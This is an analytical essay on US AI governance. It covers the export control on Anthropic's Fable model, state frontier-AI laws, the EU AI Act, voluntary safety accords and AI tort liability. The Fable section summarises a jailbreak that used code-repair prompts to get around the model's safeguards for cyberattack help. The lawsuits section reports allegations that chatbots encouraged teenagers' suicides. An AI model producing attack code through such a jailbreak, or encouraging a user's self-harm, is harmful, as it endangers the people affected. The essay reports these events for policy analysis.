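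The department had two possible replies. One is that access can leak the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of prompts and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this, which is called distillation. The comparison with object code weakens this reply, because using object code does not count as a release even though someone could, with much work, extract the technology from it.

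The other reply is that Fable's answers may themselves contain controlled technology. The rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. Working attack code might therefore count as technology, and Fable would release it by giving it to a user. This seems the better argument, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models without mentioning any type of answer.

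On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Such suits are hard to win. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the Act altogether or violated the Constitution. A short-lived order may also end before a judge can rule on it.

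### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered.

Rozenshtein reports the account of David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and the export control was a last resort. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said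 the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It believed that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, some older and much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

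If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but the letter still has a reasonable defence. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, and Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Officials could have feared that one gap in Fable's safeguards would lead to a wider one, which would give the public access to those abilities. However, Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

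Without published reasons for the export control, outsiders could not rule out that officials were punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials intended the control as punishment.

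### Fast, but without a standard

The department acted three days after the launch, which a regulator that Congress had not yet created could not have done. If Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, that speed would have been invaluable. The order also led to a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

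Some of the speed came from skipping checks. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said the law did not require such a review. That may be acceptable in an emergency, but officials can usually explain an order by the following week, even if they cannot do so on a Friday evening. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department what evidence it had, whether it had tested other models, and what Anthropic would have to do for the control to be lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In mid-July, Bailey (2026) noted in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the government had still not officially explained why it had imposed or lifted the restrictions.

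The department also did not publish a standard. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two it might have used. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government restricts a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do. This avoids costly restrictions that deny an adversary nothing. Under a capability standard, the government restricts a model that has a dangerous ability, even if others on the market have it too. This lets the government act without waiting for proof, which may come only after the ability has spread irreversibly.

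Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would nearly settle the dispute in its favour under the incremental standard. It would be irrelevant under the capability standard, but then the makers of those other models should also have received letters.

The remedy did not fit the problem either. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, whatever their nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, American criminals would have kept their access, while the company's foreign engineers, who might have helped fix the fault, would have lost theirs. The order also cut off people who were using Mythos to defend software, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable. Congress designed export law to keep technology from foreign powers. An agency with authority over unsafe products could have ordered Anthropic to repair the safeguard by a set date.

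Bailey calls the episode "vibe policymaking". He argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on them and no institution built to do either. Hoefer is less pessimistic about the institutions, since a federal body already tests models. They differ less in what they propose. Bailey wants regular government access to models before release, a severity scale that ties each level of risk to a set response, and more money for that testing body.

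### Testers without powers

The Biden administration founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, and it has examined what some models can do without their safeguards. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it has no power to give developers orders.

CAISI and the Bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, but CAISI's testers had no enforcement authority and the Bureau's enforcers had little ability to test. When a member of Congress asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has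 described their view fairly, it is hard to see how their work could have supported the letter.

The department could connect the two offices without a new law. Hoefer thinks they still need a published standard that links particular test results to particular restrictions. Mayer Brown points out that the Bureau already has a holding category on its control list, where it could publish the technical features that would make a model subject to controls. Developers could then check their models before launch.

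Staffing is a harder problem. To judge whether a model adds to what an adversary can do, officials need current knowledge of models worldwide, including those anyone can download. Hoefer expects agencies without that knowledge to drift towards the capability standard, which is easier to administer and restricts far more models. The Bureau also has other work. In July it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Corrigan and Daniels may be right that a regulator can teach its aviation experts about AI, but the Bureau has no comparable group of frontier-model experts to start from.

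For now, the administration relies on cooperation backed by a threat. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may volunteer to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not volunteer. The strength of that threat depends on the legal theory behind it, and agencies have recently lost an important advantage in court.

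### The end of *Chevron* deference

Whether an agency can apply an old statute to AI depends on how judges interpret the statute. The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* helped agencies by requiring judges to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it, even if they preferred another. In June 2024 the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

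Suppose a judge thinks that "export" could reasonably include letting a foreigner use a model, but that the better reading excludes it. Under *Chevron* the department would probably have won on that point, but now it should lose. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently, but the Bureau had published the opposite view on remote access three times.

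Even the FCC's ruling on cloned voices has become less secure. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the same 1991 statute, that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", though there seems to be little reason to.

The change does little harm to agencies with clear mandates. The FAA does not need deference to show that an AI co-pilot is part of an aircraft. Corrigan and Daniels even thought that existing powers might become more practical after *Loper Bright*, because agencies that used them would not have to spend scarce resources on new regulatory processes that companies could challenge. That is plausible when an agency applies an established power to a familiar product. But the decision makes it riskier to stretch a statute to cover something new, as the Commerce Department did,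 and the safest course then is to ask Congress for clearer language.

Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion from the Fable case. He argues that if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says it wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases. The House's remote-access bill would give the Bureau authority over foreign use of controlled technology, but officials would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it.

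## Working through divided legislatures

Congress could pass a short amendment to the export law to settle whether letting a foreigner use an AI model counts as an export. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. Most bills fail by expiring rather than by being voted down, and this one will expire on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless the Senate passes it first.

### Why so few bills pass

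A bill usually starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing. AI falls under several committees. If a Senate bill required safety audits, let victims sue developers and restricted chip exports, the Commerce, Judiciary and Banking committees could each claim part of it. In the House, export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

The next obstacle is the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets 41 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Senators can avoid it by asking for unanimous consent, under which a bill passes at once if nobody objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this in September for his AI Emergency Button Act and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). About two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill by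 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Because one objection is enough to block a request for unanimous consent, neither defeat is good evidence of how many senators opposed the bill.

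Congress also has little time to pass an AI bill. Every unfinished bill lapses at the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again. Leaders also have to schedule spending bills and nominations, and members spend much of the second year campaigning. A contested AI bill that needs days of Senate debate must displace other business.

A bill that gets through all this can still be vetoed. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will be far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

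### Routes around the deadlock

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, so members attach other measures to it. The act for 2021 included a law that organised federal AI research and required the government's standards institute to write a framework for managing AI risks. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, but Congress overrode him, so an AI measure attached to a popular enough bill can become law despite a veto.

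By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, calls for the final act to include safety and legal rules for the Pentagon's AI. A defence bill is well suited to such rules but less suited to imposing duties on civilian developers, because the bill's managers tend to drop anything that might lose them votes.

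Narrow bills can pass as standalone legislation. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House approved it 409 to 2. The bill protected sympathetic victims and did not affect how anyone trains a model, advantages that a bill requiring audits of frontier models would lack.

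### Two years of trying to override the states

Many Republicans want Congress to preempt state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but only if its provisions mainly concern the budget. Senators therefore tied the ban to federal grants for broadband. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some Republicans had objected to the ban, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from voice cloning.

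Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another bill to carry the ban. They tried the annual defence act, which passed in December without the ban. President Trump then signed an order that set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but White House pressure can stop one from passing. According to *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026), a White House letter to Utah legislators effectively killed a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans. The bill's Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

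In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would enlarge the federal model-testing centre. The 269-page draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require the leading developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

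In 2025, supporters of preemption asked for ten years and offered almost nothing in return. A year later, the draft shortened the term to three years and offered audits in exchange, which was slow movement towards a deal. The deadlock that stopped federal AI safety bills also protected the state laws, so a Congress that could act more easily might have abolished the only binding American rules on frontier AI.

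### The parties before and after the midterms

Touchberry (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that in September 2026 Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation than Republicans, but members of both parties disagreed among themselves. For example, Kennedy, a conservative, wrote a bill for an emergency off switch, and few proposals are less friendly to the industry. The vice president, by contrast, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

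The November elections changed who sets the agenda but left the president's veto in place. Kennedy's and Warner's bills and the remote-access bill are still pending, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January if they do not pass before then. Anyone who wants a new regulator, such as Khanna, will have to do the same. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that the threat of a veto favours light regulation aimed at a few core concerns. Supporters of strict rules may dislike this conclusion, but the vote count supports it, because until January 2029 a federal AI law needs either President Trump's signature or a large number of Republican votes.

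### Three state laws

State legislatures face fewer obstacles. In California, New York and Illinois, a simple majority can pass an ordinary bill, and one party controls both chambers and the governorship.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

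Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Including the work on SB 1047, the effort took almost two years.

New York's law requires developers of similar size to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its duties begin in January 2027, about 22 months after the bill was introduced.

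The Illinois act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger (2026) notes in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the act passed with broad support. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires someone outside the company to check whether the company follows its published plan.

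| State | Distinctive duty | Legislature passed it | Governor signed it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework | September 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo a yearly independent audit | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2027 |

These laws are quick by the standards of new regulators, and they should produce information that no American official could previously demand, but their penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest developer that California treats as large, and negligible for OpenAI. The EU can fine the same smallest developer €15 million. California's law probably works more through embarrassment than through fines, since journalists, investors and plaintiffs can quote a company's published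 plan when the company breaks it.

### The patchwork objection

Companies and the White House complain that fifty states could write fifty different laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it can't easily follow one rule in Texas and another in Ohio. The White House adds that the cost of complying would slow American companies and help China. Bailey also considers the patchwork a drawback, but blames the federal government for creating the gap that states are filling.

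Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic reply in 1932, when he wrote that a single state can serve as a laboratory and try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Other states, or Congress, can copy what works. The three frontier laws resemble one another. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its act on the other two and that its supporters hope for a national framework led by the states. A company can handle most of the differences by following the stricter rule. For example, if it reports an incident to New York within 72 hours, it can send California the same facts on the same day. State laws would truly conflict only if one required what another prohibited.

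Calling the states "laboratories" is somewhat generous. New York's legislature passed its bill before California had enacted SB 53, and Illinois legislators passed theirs when SB 53 had been in force for about five months. They copied wording before anyone had measured its effects. The experiment also reaches beyond one state, because California's rules change how a company treats customers everywhere, including people who cannot vote in California. Still, the states have given Congress three working texts and will soon give it some evidence, which is more than it would have had if the ten-year ban had passed.

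### A legislature that did act

The EU passed a comprehensive AI law despite having 27 member governments, partly because its procedures don't require all of them to agree. Most EU laws need a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the population. No president can veto the result, and blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states.

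In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The next month, negotiators reached a compromise that kept some binding duties, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Full months since proposal |
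|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes it | April 2021 | 0 |
| Enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can fine providers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
| Most high-risk duties apply, after the delay | December 2027 | 79 |

The original timetable would have started the high-risk duties in month 63. According to Snow, the delay followed sustained lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from Washington, though European officials described it as relief for smaller firms. Both explanations may be true, since the technical standards that companies needed were also late. Companies that lose on a statute's content can evidently still lobby to delay its requirements after it passes.

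Legislators who reopen a law can strengthen it as well as weaken it, and European legislators used the same period to add protection. After Grok produced sexualised images of women and girls, the Parliament voted to ban "nudification" apps, which make such images without consent.

The European timetable is discouraging for anyone who thinks there is little time to regulate AI. If Congress began work on a comprehensive act in January 2027 and moved at the EU's pace, the act would enter into force in April 2030, and regulators could first fine frontier developers in April 2032. California's law took a year from bill to entry into force, which is a better target, but it could move that fast because it required much less.

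### Promises instead of a statute

With no federal law available, the White House has turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for four layers of control over frontier models. As Mascellino describes them, a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this.

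The accord had no dates until December, when the administration's task force agreed some with the companies. Stan gives the full list:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

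The auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one on 31 December and keep its promise even if the audit took years.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequence for a company that breaks it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Officials would have to use some other power. If a company falsely told the public that an auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, could treat the claim as deceptive. But the Commission could do little about a company that openly withdrew. The president could also punish a company by other means, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June showed, although nothing would tie the punishment to the accord's terms.

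President Biden first sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. Fifteen companies had made them by the end of 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called them cornerstones of responsible innovation. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for the promise to protect model weights from theft. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where they have good reason to be discreet. But outsiders cannot rely on these commitments if they cannot check whether companies have kept them.

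The new accord is better in that respect because it includes auditors. Its signatories also accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. If Congress does legislate, companies that have hired auditors voluntarily will find it hard to call a legal duty to do so unworkable. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2027 unless Congress preempts its law.

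### A commission with six months

Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, thinks Congress needs help getting ready to write an AI law. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she proposes a bipartisan commission that would issue its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of industry, including AI developers.

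The commission would answer four questions. What should the federal government do, and what capabilities does it need? What responsibilities do developers and the businesses that use their models have, and how should the law enforce them? How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks? Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

Baird's main precedent is the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the six-month effort in that example was private. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force in April 2002 that took about six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence. Congress created the 9/11 Commission only in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks, in an intelligence bill. The commission reported in July 2004, and Congress passed a law based on its work that December, 25 months after creating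 the commission. At the same pace, an AI commission created in February 2027 would lead to a law in March 2029.

The precedent is good evidence that a commission can produce agreement, though Baird's would differ in its membership. Five Republicans and five Democrats signed a unanimous report in an election year, and Congress adopted much of it within five months. They could subpoena witnesses, and the victims' families lobbied hard for their recommendations. The law barred serving officials from membership, whereas Baird's commission would include serving committee leaders. These leaders could advance a bill they had helped to design, but they might also bring their committees' rivalries with them. The commission's industry members would know the technology but have a financial interest in what it recommended.

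Congress already has plenty of advice on AI. In the defence act for 2019, it created a national security commission on AI, which delivered its final report in March 2021. Later defence acts adopted some of the commission's proposals. A House task force with twelve members from each party published 89 recommendations in December 2024. Neither report led to a law on frontier models. Another report could help if members disagree because they don't understand the options, but it will mostly postpone the argument if they disagree because they or their donors want different things.

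A commission would be more useful if Congress promised in advance to vote on its proposals. In several rounds of military base closures, Congress let a commission's list take effect once the president approved it, unless both chambers voted to stop it. A draft AI law could not take effect that way, but Congress could guarantee it a vote without amendments or a filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements. Members would have to agree on that procedure before they knew what the commission would propose, which may be easier than agreeing on the proposals themselves.

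Baird would have the government immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies, without waiting for the report. That also takes an act of Congress, unless an existing statute gives an agency the power. Until an act passes, the reviewers can work inside the companies only with the companies' consent.

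## Courts and liability law

Someone injured by an AI product can sue its maker without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. Courts decide such suits under tort law, which sets out when one private party must compensate another for harm. Every American state already has tort law, most of which judges developed case by case.

### How damages change conduct in advance

An injured person usually claims negligence and must prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, that this breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind that money can compensate (damages). If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug and she loses a kidney, her lawyers must show that the developer should have foreseen such a question, that a reasonable developer would have prevented the answer, that she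 would not have taken the dose anyway, and what losing the kidney has cost her.

Tort law governs even companies that never go to court, because they can predict what a court would make them pay. If a developer sees a one-in-ten chance each year of paying $50 million for dosing errors, its expected cost is $5 million a year. A filter that costs $2 million and stops four fifths of the errors is worth buying before anyone is hurt, even if no official has thought of it. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand turned the same comparison into a test of negligence. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

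Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In the example, a developer that installs the filter has probably met its duty of care, so under negligence the victims bear the remaining $1 million a year. Under strict liability the developer pays that too, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered and to withdraw a product that does more harm than it earns.

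This difference matters more for frontier AI than for simple products such as ladders. A plaintiff who alleges negligence usually has to name a precaution the defendant should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe. A developer that took the same precautions as its rivals will often look reasonable.

### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses the consequences. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it is too poor to be worth suing. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, its expected liability is at most 1 percent of that, or $1 billion. A company that cares only about its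 own losses will refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

Strict liability can make this worse. Suppose a precaution costs $950 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Under strict liability, it lowers the developer's expected payments from $1 billion to $100 million. That saves less than the precaution costs, so the developer does without it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if disaster strikes, so it saves the full $1 billion and has reason to spend the $950 million. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can determine afterwards which precaution was reasonable.

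The largest AI companies are worth far more than $100 billion, which reduces the problem, but probably by less than their share prices suggest. Much of an AI developer's value is the profit investors expect it to make, and those expectations would collapse if its model caused a disaster.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed proposal for using tort law against these risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, criticises current law for requiring proof of negligence and for restricting punitive damages (payments beyond compensation). Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February, *Tort Law as a Tool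 for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists three remedies: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

Courts could adopt strict liability themselves. They already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* puts frontier AI development in the same class as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a developer would be strictly liable if its model broke into a hospital's network but not if the model gave bad tax advice. A state's highest court could take this step in a single case, although the legislature could reverse it. Defendants would reply that chatbots are hard to call uncommon when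 hundreds of millions of people use them. Weil's better answer is that very few companies train frontier models.

The punitive damages are meant for near misses, accidents that did modest harm but could have been catastrophic. They would make the developer pay in advance for a disaster too large for it to cover. Suppose the flaw that creates the 1 percent risk of a trillion-dollar disaster also has a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident first, with $10 million of damage. Ordinary liability leaves $9 billion of the $10 billion expected loss uncovered. If the court would add $45 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the 20 percent chance of paying them adds $9 billion to the developer's expected liability. The total is then about $10 billion, which matches the expected loss.

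Judges would have trouble awarding such a sum on their own. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or reckless disregard of others, and many cap them by statute. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 4,500 times. In 1993 the Court had upheld an award of 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. That reasoning also applies to Weil's near misses, but at a far larger scale. A legislature could lift the state caps and give developers fair warning, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

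Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil acknowledges that liability could give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots". He would therefore allow the extra damages only if the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. That seems the right condition, but a judge would have to settle a question on which AI researchers often disagree.

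Compulsory insurance needs a legislature, because a court cannot order a company to buy cover before it has hurt anyone. An insurer would have reason to inspect the developer's safety measures because its own money would be at stake, but it could not cover the worst cases. American nuclear operators carry $500 million of private cover per site, backed by an industry pool of about $16 billion, which would pay for less than 2 percent of a trillion-dollar loss. Insurance would therefore help most with small companies that could not pay for even moderate harm.

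### Three lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after a long attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She also treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. This opened the way to strict liability for defective products, an older and narrower rule than the one Weil wants.

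The company agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The amounts are not public. No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's case, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. CNN also reports that after the first lawsuits the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations. Senators were also investigating the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for these changes.

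Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design was defective. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and introduced them in September. In November it denied responsibility in court and blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. The controls came well before any judgment, as deterrence theory predicts, though bad publicity alone might have prompted them.

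The largest payment settled a lawsuit over books. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for using copies of their books to train its models (*Bartz v. Anthropic*). Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

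| Case | First harm | Lawsuit | Result | Harm to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement for an undisclosed sum, January 2026 | 22 months |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, introduced without a ruling, September 2025 | 5 months |
| *Bartz* | Early 2021 | August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 | About 55 months |

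Unlike the two families, the authors could seek damages without proving what they had lost, because Congress lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 for wilful copying. Across 480,000 works, Anthropic faced possible damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. Legislators who want courts to be effective against AI companies could set fixed damages for other wrongs, such as concealing a serious accident. The *Bartz* settlement also shows the limits of a large payment, because Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books and the ruling left it free to keep training models on books it bought.

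### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt, as Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and between $50 million and $100 million in assets.

Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal costs but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), so the lawsuits alone do not explain its failure. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, and by August it was losing $8–9 million a month (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

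The Character.ai case is better evidence of what victims can collect. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In this month's auction, one bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The two offers total about 5 percent of the 2023 valuation. If juries had awarded ten families $20 million each, the sales would have covered at most 26 percent of the total, and people with injury claims are normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Filing for bankruptcy also automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, and a buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of earlier claims.

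Shavell's theory predicts that a company with few assets has little reason to be careful, because its owners have almost nothing to lose from another lawsuit. In August 2024, before the first family sued, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and hire back its founders, and much of that went to buying out investors. Garcia also sued Google, Judge Conway kept it in the case, and it joined the settlement. When a company can't pay, plaintiffs can sometimes sue a richer partner, but they have to show that the partner had a part in the harm.

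State officials can also intervene through bankruptcy court. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block a bankrupt chatbot startup's sale because it would transfer intimate chat logs, some of them children's (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company now says the buyer will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

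### Delay, proof and disclosure

Lawsuits are slow, but so are the alternatives. Garcia's settlement came 22 months after her son's death, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened 25 months after the government proposed it. A lawsuit can influence companies from the day someone files it. When a court adopts a new rule, it usually applies the rule to past conduct too, so a developer that expects courts to adopt strict liability in 2029 has a reason to be careful now. Delay does more damage when the developer may go out of business before the judgment, or when the first accident is so catastrophic that there is no later chance to prevent another.

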